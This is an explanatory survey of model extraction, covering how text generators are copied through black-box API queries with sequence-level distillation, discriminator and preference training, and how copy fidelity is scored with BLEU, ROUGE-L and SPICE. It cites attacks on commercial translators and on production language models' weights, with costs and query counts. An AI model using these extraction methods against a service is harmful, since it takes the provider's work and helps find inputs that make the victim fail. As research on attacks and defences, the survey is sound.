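# Copying Text-Generation Models Through Black-Box Queries, and Measuring How Faithful the Copy Is

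## What does it mean to copy a text generator?

Model extraction means building a copy of a machine-learning model without access to its internal workings. The copier sends inputs to the original, records its outputs, and trains a second model on the pairs. Researchers first did this with classifiers, which sort an input into one of a few categories (for example, spam or not spam), and have since done it with systems that write text, such as translators and summarisers. It is easy to check whether a copied classifier agrees with the original, but hard to define agreement for text generators, in large part because of how they produce text.

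### How a text generator writes

Companies that sell translation or summarisation usually keep the model on their own machines and offer access through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests and receive replies. Customers typically pay per query (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025, *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*). A translation service takes in a sentence in one language and returns a sentence in another. For example, "The green witch arrived" becomes "Llegó la bruja verde" (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Speech and Language Processing*). A summariser takes in a long document and returns a few sentences, and an image captioner takes in a picture and returns a sentence describing it. A textbook chapter from the translation project NiuTrans defines text generation as any task that outputs text, whatever the form of the input.

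The model represents text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, a Google system split "Jet makers feud" into J, et, makers, fe and ud. A list for this kind of splitting commonly has 8,000 to 32,000 entries. The model writes one token at a time. At each step, it uses the source text and what it has written so far to compute a probability for every token on the list.

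The model supplies the whole set of probabilities, and picking one token from that set is a separate decision with its own rule, as Aboulalaâ (2026) stresses in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*. The simplest rule, greedy choice, always takes the most probable token. It can miss the most probable text, as a toy example from Jurafsky and Martin shows. The only words are "yes" and "ok". For the first position, "yes" has probability 0.5 and "ok" has 0.4, so greedy choice takes "yes". The best continuation is another "yes" at 0.4, which gives the whole text a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. But "ok" followed by "ok" has a probability of 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28.

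Beam search reduces the problem by keeping several unfinished texts at each step. If it keeps two, both "yes" and "ok" remain after the first step, and "ok ok" scores highest after the second. Translation systems generally keep between five and ten.

Sampling picks each token at random according to its probability. Aboulalaâ compares this to throwing a dart at a line divided into segments whose lengths match the tokens' probabilities, so a token with probability 0.45 comes up 45% of the time. In practice, developers usually discard the least likely tokens first. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that greedy choice and beam search always return the same text for the same input, while sampling can return different text. Beam search suits translation and summarisation, where the input largely determines the output, but developers of conversational systems had mostly abandoned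 it by 2026.

The rule matters for copying because it affects the text the customer sees. Two services could run the same model and still answer "yes yes" and "ok ok", because one chose greedily and the other searched. Someone who copies a service from its text copies the model and the rule together, usually without knowing the rule.

### What the copier has to work with

The victim model is the model being copied. The copy, which papers also call an imitation model, a substitute, a student or an extracted model, is trained on the victim's answers. Black-box access means that the copier can send inputs and read outputs but does not have the victim's training data or its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). With text generators, the copier usually doesn't see the victim's output probabilities either. In *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, Wallace,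 Stern and Song (2020) used only the translated sentences. The query budget is the number of inputs the copier may send, and since most services charge for use, it is also a sum of money.

Training one model on another's outputs is also called distillation. Developers routinely distil their own models, for instance to get a small, fast translator from a large, slow one. Copying somebody else's model is harder, according to Wallace and colleagues, for two reasons. The copier does not know the victim's training data, so the queries tend to be out-of-domain, meaning of a different kind from that data. The copier also sees only finished text, whereas a developer who owns both models can train the student to match the teacher's full set of probabilities at each step.

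None of this recovers the victim's weights, and queries alone could not identify them exactly. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) explain why in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*. In a common type of network, doubling the weights and the constant that feed into a unit, and halving the weights that lead out of it, leaves the network's outputs unchanged. Countless different networks therefore answer every query identically.

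Other research tries to recover a model's weights, up to harmless rearrangements of this kind, but it has been limited to small networks or small parts of large ones. In *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction*, Foerster, Mullins and colleagues (2024) took 98 minutes to extract a network with 16,721 parameters that reads handwritten digits. The language model GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, about ten million times as many. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered weights from commercial language models, but only those of the final layer. This cost under $20 for two of OpenAI's models, ada and babbage. Besides text, the method needed the API to report probabilities for the most likely tokens and let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. OpenAI and Google have since changed their APIs to block the method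 or make it more expensive.

Copying a text generator means training a new network, perhaps of a quite different design, to behave like the victim model. The copy is judged by how closely its answers resemble the victim's.

### Three standards of likeness

Jagielski and colleagues distinguish three goals for copying a model. The first is task accuracy, where the copy should do the job well and the victim's answers serve only as training data. The second is fidelity, where the copy should agree with the victim on a specified kind of input, even when the victim is wrong. The third is functional equivalence, where the copy should give the same output as the victim on every possible input, including gibberish.

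Task accuracy and fidelity conflict wherever the victim makes mistakes. The English word "bass" can mean a fish (*lubina* in Spanish) or an instrument (*bajo*). Suppose the victim is a translation service that writes *lubina* in a sentence about a jazz trio. A copy with perfect fidelity would repeat that mistake, while a copy with perfect task accuracy would write *bajo*.

A competitor would rather have the copy that writes *bajo*. *CATER* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual commercial motives as avoiding the service's charges or launching a rival to it. Somebody studying the victim's weaknesses needs the copy that writes *lubina*. They search for inputs that make the copy fail, then try the same inputs on the victim. The search is far easier with a model whose weights are at hand, but the method works only to the extent that both models fail on the same inputs. Functional equivalence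 would also let them examine the copy's internal workings for things that nobody intended the victim to learn. A single project can have both aims. Wallace and colleagues wanted translations about as good as the victim's, but they also wanted the copy to make the victim's errors so that they could look for more of them.

Researchers use "fidelity" in different senses. Carlini and colleagues, for example, use it for agreement on all inputs, which is functional equivalence in the older scheme. The narrower sense, agreement on a limited set of inputs, is more useful for text because nobody can test a translator on every possible sentence.

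Training a copy on the victim's answers does not make it functionally equivalent to the victim, even when the copier knows the victim's exact training set-up. Jagielski and colleagues tested this with a classifier for pictures of clothing. Copy and victim agreed on 93.4% of ordinary test pictures and on about 60% of images made of random pixels. Giving the copy the same random starting weights and the same order of training examples raised agreement on the test pictures only to 93.7%. The remaining disagreement came from tiny variations in how the graphics chips did their arithmetic. These figures come from one small image task, but the randomness in training that caused the disagreement affects neural networks generally.

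Jagielski and colleagues define fidelity as the average similarity between the copy's answers and the victim's over a chosen kind of input. Anyone using this definition must choose both the kind of input and the similarity function, a rule that takes the two models' answers and returns a score. They used the simplest rule, which gives 1 if the two labels match and 0 if they do not, and left other rules to later work.

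### From labels to sentences

That rule had worked well for the simplest models. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) copied classifiers that they had trained in their own Amazon and BigML accounts to stand in for victims. One type, logistic regression, multiplies each of *d* input numbers by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and turns the sum into a probability. Amazon's service reported the probability to high precision, so each query gave the researchers one equation, and *d* + 1 queries were enough to solve for the weights and the constant. Copying a digit recogniser on Amazon took 650 queries. Two decision trees on BigML, copied by a different method, took 1,150 and 4,013. The copies gave the same label as the victims on every input tested. When the researchers used only labels, some attacks needed up to 100 times as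 many queries.

Copying a large language model by solving equations in this way is infeasible. Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, returned to training a copy on the original model's replies. They copied versions of BERT, a pretrained language model, that had been adapted to tasks such as judging whether a sentence is positive or negative and answering questions about a paragraph. They had none of these models' training data, so they sent sentences from Wikipedia, or sometimes strings of random words, and used the replies to train a BERT of their own.

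Copying the sentiment model took 67,349 queries and cost about $62. The victim classified 93.1% of test sentences correctly, the copy trained on Wikipedia text classified 91.4% correctly, and the two agreed on 94.9%. These numbers imply that both were wrong on about 5.2% of the sentences, compared with about 0.6% if their errors had been unrelated. The task has only two labels, so whenever both were wrong, they gave the same answer. Since the victim was wrong on 6.9% of the sentences, the copy repeated about three quarters of its mistakes. Almost any model would presumably get some of these sentences wrong, and the figures do not separate those from mistakes that the copy picked up from the victim.

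Withholding the probabilities made little difference here, since a copy trained on labels alone scored 91.3%. This suggested that a service that returns only text might also be copied.

The match-or-no-match rule already fit question answering poorly, because an answer is a stretch of words from the paragraph and two answers can partly overlap. Krishna and colleagues found that the copy and the victim gave identical answers 77.6% of the time, but scored 86.6 out of 100 with partial credit for shared words. The models and questions were the same, so the nine-point difference came entirely from the choice of similarity function.

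Agreement also depended on the inputs. The partial-credit score fell to 59.2 on nonsense questions of the kind the copy had trained on, which Krishna and colleagues took as a sign of poor functional equivalence. That judgment may be slightly harsh, because five victims that differed only in their random seed scored just 53.0 against one another on such questions.

The plain rule fails for a generator. "The green witch arrived" has at least two good Spanish translations, "Llegó la bruja verde" and "La bruja verde llegó". If the victim writes the first and the copy writes the second, the rule returns 0. It also returns 0 if the copy writes "Llegó la bruja roja", which means "The red witch arrived". Comparing the sentences position by position is worse, because the mistranslation matches the victim's sentence in three of four positions and the good translation matches it in none.

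Exact matches also become less likely as outputs get longer. A copy that picks the victim's next token 98% of the time, given the same text so far, would reproduce a 25-token sentence exactly about 60% of the time and a 100-token summary about 13% of the time. If the service samples its output, the same input can produce different texts, so even the victim's own outputs will often not match each other.

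Work on copying generators came late, perhaps partly for this reason. As late as 2022, He and colleagues wrote that most earlier attacks had been limited to classification. Wallace and colleagues had already copied the translation systems of Google, Bing and Systran in 2020. As the similarity function they used BLEU, a score for shared words and short phrases that translation researchers normally use to compare a system's output with a human translation. They scored each copy's output against the human translations, as usual, and then against the victim's own translations.

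## How can a generator be copied from its text outputs alone?

The basic procedure is the same as for a classifier, except that the recorded answers are texts. To copy a translation service, for example, the copier needs only sentences in the source language, because the service supplies the translations. The copier can start from an untrained network or from a pretrained model that already writes fluent text. After training, the copier tests the copy on inputs left out of training, because the copy could do well on the training inputs by memorising the answers.

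*A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the training as a search for the model with the lowest total loss over the recorded pairs. The loss measures how far the copy is from the victim's answer, and training adjusts the copy's weights to lower it. In ordinary distillation, the loss compares the two models' probabilities. A copier who receives only text needs a different loss, and the standard one comes from work on making translation models smaller.

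### From probabilities to a single text

Let q be the probability that the original model (the teacher) gives to a token at a given position in a text, and p the probability that the model in training (the student) gives to it. The usual loss at that position is the cross-entropy, −Σ q ln p, summed over every token in the vocabulary. It is lowest when the student gives every token the same probability as the teacher does.

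Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, applied the same formula to whole translations, because one wrong token can spoil the ones that follow. If x is the source sentence and y is a possible translation, the loss is

−Σ q(y | x) ln p(y | x)

summed over every possible y. With a list of 32,000 tokens, there are more than 10¹¹² texts of 25 tokens, so nobody can compute this sum. Kim and Rush kept a single text, ŷ, which was the translation that the teacher's beam search returned. They treated ŷ as if the teacher had given it a probability of 1 and every other text a probability of 0. All the terms but one then disappear, leaving −ln p(ŷ | x). The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so the loss becomes

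−Σ ln p(ŷₜ | ŷ₁ … ŷₜ₋₁, x)

where ŷₜ is the token at position t and the sum runs over the positions in the text.

Kim and Rush called this sequence-level distillation. They had the teacher's probabilities and dropped them to make the computation feasible, but a copier without those probabilities can compute the same loss. *SODA* (2026), which proposes a newer method, calls sequence-level distillation the dominant approach to distilling language models through text alone. In *Medical Multimodal Model Stealing Attacks via Adversarial Domain Alignment*, Shen, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) used the same token-by-token loss to copy a model that writes reports on chest X-rays, with an image in place of the source sentence.

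Suppose the victim translates "the green witch" as "la bruja verde", and each word is one token. The copy gives "la" a probability of 0.5. After "la", it gives "bruja" 0.8, and after "la bruja", it gives "verde" 0.25. The probability of the whole phrase is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.1, so the loss is −ln 0.1 = 2.30. The three tokens contribute 0.69, 0.22 and 1.39, so "verde" accounts for most of the loss. If training raises the probability of "verde" to 0.5 and changes nothing else, the loss falls to 1.61.

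### What a single text leaves out

Suppose the victim gave "verde" a probability of 0.6 and "verdosa" ("greenish") 0.4 at the third position. A student trained on those probabilities would minimize its loss by matching them, while a copy trained on the text minimizes its loss by giving "verde" a probability of 1. A victim that picks the most likely token would have returned the same text if it had given "verde" 0.99, so the copier can't tell whether the probability was 0.6 or 0.99, or that "verdosa" was the second most likely token.

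Kim and Rush's measurements show how little of a model's output distribution a single text captures. Their English–German teacher gave its greedy translation only 1.3% of the total probability on average, and the five translations from a beam search together held 2.8%. The rest was spread over other possible translations, many of which presumably differed by a word or two.

Training on the teacher's texts made the student a better translator than a model of the same size trained on human translations, but a worse match for the teacher's uncertainty. The student gave its own greedy translation 16.9% of the probability, while the teacher gave its own 1.3% and the model trained on human translations gave its own 0.9%. The student also gave less probability to the human translations in the test set, so its perplexity was much higher, at 22.7 against 8.2 for the model trained on human translations.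 Yet the student's greedy translations scored 18.9 BLEU against those same human translations, compared with 14.7 for the other model.

The lack of probabilities did not limit translation quality in this experiment. When Kim and Rush added the teacher's token probabilities to ordinary training on human translations, the score with greedy decoding rose only from 14.7 to 15.4. They suggest that a small model does better by concentrating on translations close to the teacher's preferred one than by trying to represent every alternative.

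The result may not carry over to tasks with a wider range of good answers. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) compared text-only training with two methods that use the teacher's probabilities. On average, the three methods did about equally well in mathematics and common-sense reasoning. On open-ended instructions, both probability methods clearly improved on training without a teacher, but text-only training did not. The paper's summary describes the choice of method as marginal, which fits the reasoning results but not the instruction-following results. One of the probability methods also trained students on their own attempts, so the probabilities may not explain the whole difference.

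A copier can recover some of the victim's uncertainty by comparing many answers. If the victim writes "verde" in six out of ten similar sentences and "verdosa" in the other four, the copy will tend towards probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 in such sentences. Outputs that fit no pattern are harder to learn. In *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, Dankers and Raunak (2025) found that student models reproduced very few of the translations in which the teacher model was least confident, although nothing in the training text marked them as doubtful. A copy may therefore differ most from its victim on outputs where the victim was least confident.

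### Why the text is still a good teacher

Each answer contains many labels. A 25-token translation gives the copy 25 predictions to learn, each based on the source sentence and the tokens before it.

Machine output is also more regular than human writing. Human translators may render the same phrase in several ways, and a model trained on their work has to account for all of them. *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Non-autoregressive Machine Translation* (Zhou, Gu and Neubig, 2019) measured this complexity as the difficulty of predicting a word's translation from the word itself. A training set that paired every English sentence with German, Spanish and French translations scored 3.67. When a model trained on that set translated the same sentences, its output scored 2.64. Picking one of the three human translations at random gave 3.30, so the model's choices were more systematic than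 random selection.

Machine translations also follow the word order of the source more closely. One English sentence in their data begins "For more than 30 years" and says that the author Josef Winkler writes from the heart. The machine's German also began with the 30 years and translated "from the heart" word for word. The human translator started with Winkler's name and used a German idiom about writing one's troubles off one's soul. A model can learn the machine's version from simpler rules. Wallace and colleagues saw this benefit when a copy trained on a victim's translations of the victim's own training sentences learned faster than the victim had from the human translations.

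Regular text also carries the victim's faults. Dankers and Raunak had teacher models translate the source sentences from their training data, then trained smaller students on the results. The teachers reproduced only 18.4% of the original human translations exactly, so the students saw only that share of them. Yet the students reproduced the human translations 3.4% more often than models of the same size trained on all of them. They were also 57% more likely to have memorised a translation so firmly that they could complete it from at most three quarters of the source. One student, given only "Electrical industry in Dominican", wrote the German for "Electrical industry in Dominican Republic" and added the website name AmarillasLatinas.net, which it had learned from the teacher's output.

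The students also got stuck repeating a phrase 31% more often than the comparison models, though this varied widely between language pairs. The excess disappeared when the teacher used a wider beam search. Someone copying a commercial service does not usually have the victim's training sentences, so their copy would probably inherit less memorised text. But the training loss does not discourage the copy from reproducing mistakes that the victim makes regularly.

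### How generators differ from classifiers

A label from a two-class sentiment classifier gives at most one bit of information. One token from a list of 32,000 can give up to 15 bits, and a 25-token answer up to about 374. The actual amount is much lower, because most tokens are easy to guess from the ones before them. Shen and colleagues also point out that every label from a classifier helps the copier, but only some of the tokens in a medical report have medical content, and from the rest the copy mostly learns the style of reports.

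The copier also has far more to learn. Liang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *"Yes, My LoRD." Guiding Language Model Extraction with Locality Reinforced Distillation*, argue that covering every possible input and output with the sequence-level loss would take a number of queries that grows exponentially with the length of both. They warn that a copier with a limited budget may get a model that has memorised particular answers and does poorly elsewhere. The exponential figure is a worst case that assumes the copy learns nothing general. A model that has seen "bruja verde" and "casa roja" can often put the adjective in the right place in a new phrase, and Wallace and colleagues copied commercial translators with a few million sentences.

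Sampling matters much more for a generator than for a classifier, which normally returns the same label every time. Zhou and colleagues had one teacher translate the same training sentences using four different rules for choosing tokens, and trained a student on each set:

| How the teacher chose tokens | Complexity of its text | Student's BLEU score |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling from all tokens | 3.62 | 6.6 |
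| Sampling from the ten likeliest tokens | 2.41 | 14.6 |
| Greedy choice | 1.96 | 18.9 |
| Beam search | 1.90 | 19.5 |

A student of the same design scored 11.4 when trained on human translations, so text sampled from all tokens was worse training material than human text. These students were unusually sensitive to variety in the training text, because they wrote all the words of a sentence at once and could combine words from two different good translations. A copy that writes one token at a time should be less affected, so the table is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

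A copier who repeatedly sends the same input to a service that samples will gradually see the alternatives that beam search hides, and how often each one comes up. Kim and Rush note that the average loss over many sampled texts equals the full loss over every possible text, a sum that nobody can compute directly. But each repeat uses a query that the copier could have used on a new input.

Inputs unlike the victim's training data tend to hurt copying more when the victim is a generator than when it is a classifier. Krishna and colleagues' sentiment classifier still returned a label and a probability for strings of random words, rating "circumstances meet via novel. tries 1963, Society" as positive with a probability of 99.45%. That label is meaningless as a judgment of sentiment, but the copier can still learn from it which side of the victim's decision boundary those words fall on. A generator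 may instead answer many strange inputs with nearly the same stock text, so the copy trains on one answer over and over. The inputs don't have to match the training data exactly, since Wallace and colleagues found that well-formed sentences from another domain slowed copying without preventing it.

### Why captioning is harder to query than translation

Text on almost any subject is easy to find or write, so someone copying a translation service can test how it handles a rare word by putting the word in a sentence. Testing how an image captioner describes a rare scene requires a picture of one. According to *Examining the Threat Landscape* (2025), people who copy image models either select from public photographs or generate artificial images, and the second approach takes millions of queries.

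Public photographs are probably good enough for copying a general captioner. Specialised systems are harder to copy, and the X-ray model that Shen and colleagues studied is an extreme case. Privacy rules keep most medical images out of public collections, and the model produced simplistic, repetitive reports when given everyday pictures. Krishna and colleagues, by contrast, could query their victim models with public text that resembled the models' training data.

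Captions also reveal less than translations about how the victim handled the input. A translation has to account for every part of the source sentence, so varied sentences produce varied translations. A caption mentions only a few things in the picture. If the victim outputs "a dog on a sofa", the copier can't tell whether the victim failed to recognise the lamp in the corner or recognised it and left it out. Many other captions would have suited the same picture, so the copier probably learns less from a single caption than from a single translation.

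### Training on the copy's own attempts

The sequence-level loss trains the copy to continue the victim's words, but when people use the copy, it has to continue its own. In the "la bruja verde" example, the copy is trained to predict "verde" after the victim's words "la bruja". If it starts with "una" when in use, it has to continue a text that the victim did not write, and training may not have prepared it for that. More queries do not remove this weakness.

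The owner of both models can fix this by having the student write text and then reading off the teacher's probabilities for each token in it. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that a copier cannot do the same because the service returns the victim's answer but no probabilities for the copy's answer. The copier therefore needs another way to judge the copy's answer.

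A copy can be trained on preference pairs, each containing a better and a worse answer to the same input. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes *SODA*, which pairs the victim's answer with one from the copy and trains the copy to favour the victim's. Liang and colleagues instead compare two of the copy's own answers. As training moves the copy towards the victim's answer, their method treats whichever of the two gains more probability as the better one. If neither is good enough, it uses the victim's text instead.

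*Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) distinguishes methods that use a fixed set of pairs from methods that keep judging the copy's new attempts as it changes. A fixed set can go out of date because it may contain mistakes the copy no longer makes and lack ones the copy has started to make.

Another way is to train a second network, called a discriminator, to tell the two models' answers apart. In the version by Chi and colleagues, the discriminator gives each answer a score D, and its loss is −ln σ(D(victim's answer) − D(copy's answer)), where σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal and falls to 0.13 when the victim's answer scores 2 points higher. Training adjusts the discriminator to lower this loss and the copy to write answers that score higher. The copy gets feedback on its own answers without sending them to the victim.

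The discriminator has to keep learning along with the copy. When Chi and colleagues froze it, the copy learned to get high scores without resembling the victim, and after about 300 training steps its answers were up to 1,300 tokens long. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists two other sources of feedback: scores that the victim gives in words, and a separate marking scheme for each input.

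The training objective affects which parts of the victim's behaviour the copy learns. Chi and colleagues illustrated this with a toy victim that had ten possible outputs and several peaks of probability, and a copy that could form only one peak. Training on the victim's samples spread the copy's probability over all ten outputs, while training with the discriminator concentrated it on a part that the copy could match. Kim and Rush found that training on a teacher's texts made the student more concentrated, but their teacher used beam search, which had already picked out one peak, whereas the toy victim sampled from all of them.

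The more elaborate objectives do not reliably beat the plain loss, as Liu and colleagues found with a budget of 1,000 queries. But Chi and colleagues got better results with their discriminator when they copied GPT-5-Chat, an OpenAI model. The copy trained with the plain loss shared more short word sequences with GPT-5-Chat, but its answers received lower ratings for quality.

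## How do BLEU, ROUGE-L and SPICE score a text?

Chi and colleagues counted word sequences that their copy's output shared with the victim's, and most papers on copying generators do something similar. These papers use scores that other researchers designed for judging translations, summaries and captions when human evaluation would be too slow or expensive. Each score's formula compares a candidate, which is the text a system wrote, with a reference, which is normally a text a person wrote for the same input. The formulas work the same way whoever wrote the reference, so a researcher can use the victim's output as the reference, as Wallace and colleagues did.

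### BLEU

According to *TensorBLEU* (2025), Papineni and colleagues introduced BLEU (Bilingual Evaluation Understudy) in 2002 because human evaluation of machine translation was slow and expensive. For each n from one to four, BLEU computes the candidate text's precision, which is the share of its n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) that also appear in the reference.

Take the reference "other places in the country had similar rooms" and the candidate "other sites in the country had similar rooms":

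| Length in words | n-grams in the candidate | Missing from the reference | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | "sites" | 7/8 |
| 2 | 7 | "other sites", "sites in" | 5/7 |
| 3 | 6 | "other sites in", "sites in the" | 4/6 |
| 4 | 5 | "other sites in the", "sites in the country" | 3/5 |

BLEU is the geometric mean of the four precisions, multiplied by a brevity penalty (BP):

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼

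Here the four precisions multiply to 1/4, and the fourth root of 1/4 is 0.707. The two sentences have the same length, so the penalty is 1 and the score is 0.707. Researchers usually multiply by 100 and write 70.7.

Plain precision is easy to inflate. A candidate that repeated "the" eight times would have a one-word precision of 8/8, because "the" occurs in the reference. BLEU therefore lets each n-gram in the reference match only once, a rule called clipping, which lowers the precision to 1/8.

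Leaving out uncertain words could also raise a system's precision, so BLEU has a brevity penalty. If the candidate has c words and the reference has r, the penalty is 1 when c is at least r, and exp(1 − r/c) when c is smaller. For example, every n-gram in "in the country had similar rooms" appears in the reference, so all four precisions are 1. But the candidate has six words and the reference has eight, so the penalty is exp(1 − 8/6) = 0.717 and the score is 71.7. The complete sentence with "sites" scored slightly lower.

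Long candidates need no separate penalty, since extra words lower the precision. BLEU therefore depends on which text is the reference. If the six-word text is the reference and the eight-word original is the candidate, the score is 68.0 instead of 71.7.

The score also depends on where a wrong word falls. "Sites" is the second word, so it spoils only two of the five four-word phrases. Replacing "country" with "region" spoils four of them, and the score is 50.0. Replacing "rooms" with "halls" at the end spoils one, and the score is 84.1.

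### From one sentence to a test set

BLEU's formula gives 0 whenever any of the four precisions is 0, and short sentences often have no four-word match. If the reference is "the green witch arrived" and the candidate is "the green witch came", the precisions are 3/4, 2/3, 1/2 and 0/1, so the score is 0 even though three of the four words match.

Papineni and colleagues meant BLEU for whole test sets, where this rarely happens. Corpus BLEU adds up the matches and the n-grams over all the sentences before dividing. For a test set of the witch sentence and the "sites" sentence, the precisions are 10/12, 7/10, 5/8 and 3/6, and the corpus score is 65.3, while the average of the two sentence scores is 35.4. If a paper reports "BLEU" without specifying which of these it computed, readers may badly misread the score.

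Researchers who need a score for each sentence use smoothing, which replaces a count of zero with a small number. One common method, exponential smoothing, counts half a match for the first length with no matches. This raises the witch sentence from 0 to 59.5. Other methods give different values, so sentence scores are comparable only if they use the same smoothing.

ROUGE-L, SPICE and BERTScore work differently. They give each text its own score, and the score for a test set is normally the average.

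### ROUGE-L

Lin introduced ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation) in 2004 as a package of measures for summaries. Recall is the share of the reference that the candidate covers, which matters in a summary because leaving out a main point is a serious fault. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, and ROUGE-2 counts shared two-word phrases. ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them.

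A program finds the length of this series by filling in a table. Let L(i, j) be the length of the longest series shared by the first i words of the candidate and the first j words of the reference. L(i, j) is 0 when i or j is 0. If word i of the candidate matches word j of the reference, then L(i, j) = L(i−1, j−1) + 1. Otherwise L(i, j) is the larger of L(i−1, j) and L(i, j−1). The last cell gives the length for the full texts.

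In the "sites" example, the longest shared series is "other in the country had similar rooms", which has seven words. Dividing by the candidate's eight words gives the precision P, and dividing by the reference's eight words gives the recall R, so both are 0.875. The F-score combines them:

F = (1 + β²)PR / (R + β²P)

When β is 1, as in most current papers, this becomes 2PR/(P + R) and gives precision and recall equal weight. The score here is again 0.875, or 87.5 out of 100. A larger β gives recall more weight.

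The choice between recall, precision and F-score matters when the texts differ in length. Suppose a 200-word candidate shares 60 words, in the same order, with a 100-word reference. Its recall is 0.6, its precision is 0.3 and its F-score is 0.4. Reporting recall alone would make this overlong candidate look much better than reporting the F-score.

ROUGE-L allows gaps between matching words, so it gives the same score to every candidate that replaces one word of the reference with a word not found in it. BLEU can give such candidates different scores, as these five show. The reference is still "other places in the country had similar rooms".

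| Candidate | BLEU | ROUGE-L (F) |
|---|---|---|
| other sites in the country had similar rooms | 70.7 | 87.5 |
| other places in the region had similar rooms | 50.0 | 87.5 |
| other places in the country had similar halls | 84.1 | 87.5 |
| in the country had similar rooms | 71.7 | 85.7 |
| in the country other places had similar rooms | 0 | 75.0 |

The last candidate has all the right words but shares no four-word phrase with the reference, so its BLEU score is 0 without smoothing. ROUGE-L still counts the six words "in the country had similar rooms", which appear in the same order in both texts.

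Because summaries usually have several sentences, Lin defined a second version of ROUGE-L, which papers also call ROUGE-L. It compares each sentence of the reference with every sentence of the candidate and pools the matching words. Suppose the reference has the sentences "the storm closed the airport" and "thousands of passengers waited", and the candidate has the same sentences in reverse order. Treating each summary as one long string of words gives a shared series of five words out of nine, or a score of 55.6. Comparing sentence by sentence gives 100.

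### SPICE

Scores that count shared words can rate two captions as similar even when they describe very different pictures. Anderson, Fernando and colleagues (2016), in *SPICE*, compared the captions "A young girl standing on top of a tennis court" and "A giraffe standing on top of a green field". The pictures have almost nothing in common, but the captions share the phrase "standing on top of a", and their ROUGE-L score is 63.2. SPICE (Semantic Propositional Image Caption Evaluation) instead compares the individual claims that the captions make about a picture, and gives this pair a score of 0.

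To extract the claims, a program called a parser works out the caption's grammar, such as which noun an adjective belongs to. Nine rules then turn the grammar into a scene graph, a record of the objects in the caption, their attributes and the relations between them. For example, one rule takes "young girl" and records a girl with the attribute "young". The program also reduces words to their base form, so that "girls" can match "girl".

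The scene graph yields a list of tuples, each containing one claim. A tuple has one element for an object, two for an attribute and three for a relation. The reference "a young girl standing on a tennis court" gives six:

- (girl)
- (court)
- (girl, young)
- (girl, standing)
- (court, tennis)
- (girl, on, court)

The candidate "a girl on a court" gives three tuples, (girl), (court) and (girl, on, court). All three are in the reference, so the precision is 3/3 = 1. The candidate omits the reference's other three tuples, so the recall is 3/6 = 0.5. SPICE is the F-score with equal weights, 2 × 1 × 0.5 / (1 + 0.5) = 0.67.

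Two tuples match if their words have the same base form or if WordNet, a database of English word meanings, lists them as synonyms. SPICE gives no partial credit. If the reference used "on top of" and WordNet did not list this as a synonym of "on", the tuple (girl, on, court) would earn no credit, although the girl and the court both match, and the score would fall to 0.44. Anderson and colleagues chose this rule because relations such as "in" and "on" are so common that they deserve no credit when they connect the wrong objects.

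Numbers count as attributes. "Two women" gives (woman) and (woman, two), so a captioner that writes "three women" gets one attribute wrong instead of adding an extra person. Because the tuples fall into categories, a researcher can compute the score for colours or numbers alone. In a 2015 captioning contest, one Microsoft entry scored 0.063 for colours, above the 0.055 scored by captions that people wrote. For numbers, it scored 0.033 and the human captions scored 0.095.

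SPICE is still in use. *Vision-Based Natural Language Scene Understanding for Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives the same formula for judging descriptions of traffic scenes.

### More than one reference

Some test sets contain more than one reference for each input. An n-gram in the candidate counts as a match under BLEU if any reference contains it. Suppose the "sites" sentence had a second reference, "the other sites in the country have rooms like these". Every n-gram in the candidate would then appear in at least one reference, and the candidate's score would rise from 70.7 to 100 even though it differs from both references.

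The effect on real test sets is smaller but still large. In *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, Post (2018) found that the Finnish output of one online translation system scored 22.04 against one reference and 25.25 against two. Some Arabic and Chinese test sets have four references, and systems had reached the low 50s on them by 2018. Post points out that such numbers give a false impression that some languages are much easier to translate than others.

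ROUGE and BERTScore usually compare the candidate with each reference separately and keep the best score. SPICE merges the scene graphs of all the references into one, so extra references can lower the score. If a second person described the tennis picture as "a girl in a white dress swings a racket", the merged graph would gain five tuples: the dress, its colour, the racket and two relations. The candidate "a girl on a court" would still have perfect precision, but its recall would fall from 3/6 to 3/11 and its SPICE score from 0.67 to 0.43.

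Anderson and colleagues found that, with 40 references per picture, captions written by people scored only 0.074. The best system scored 0.064, and a system that picked captions at random scored 0.008. Nearly all the systems scored between 0.046 and 0.064. The best score looks very low on a scale from 0 to 1, but it was close to human level by this measure.

### BERTScore

BLEU and ROUGE-L give no credit for synonyms, so replacing "places" with "sites" lowers a candidate's score as much as replacing it with an unrelated word. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) replaces exact matches with degrees of similarity. It runs the candidate and the reference through a language model such as BERT, which turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector depends on the surrounding words, so "bass" gets a different vector in a sentence about fishing than in one about jazz.

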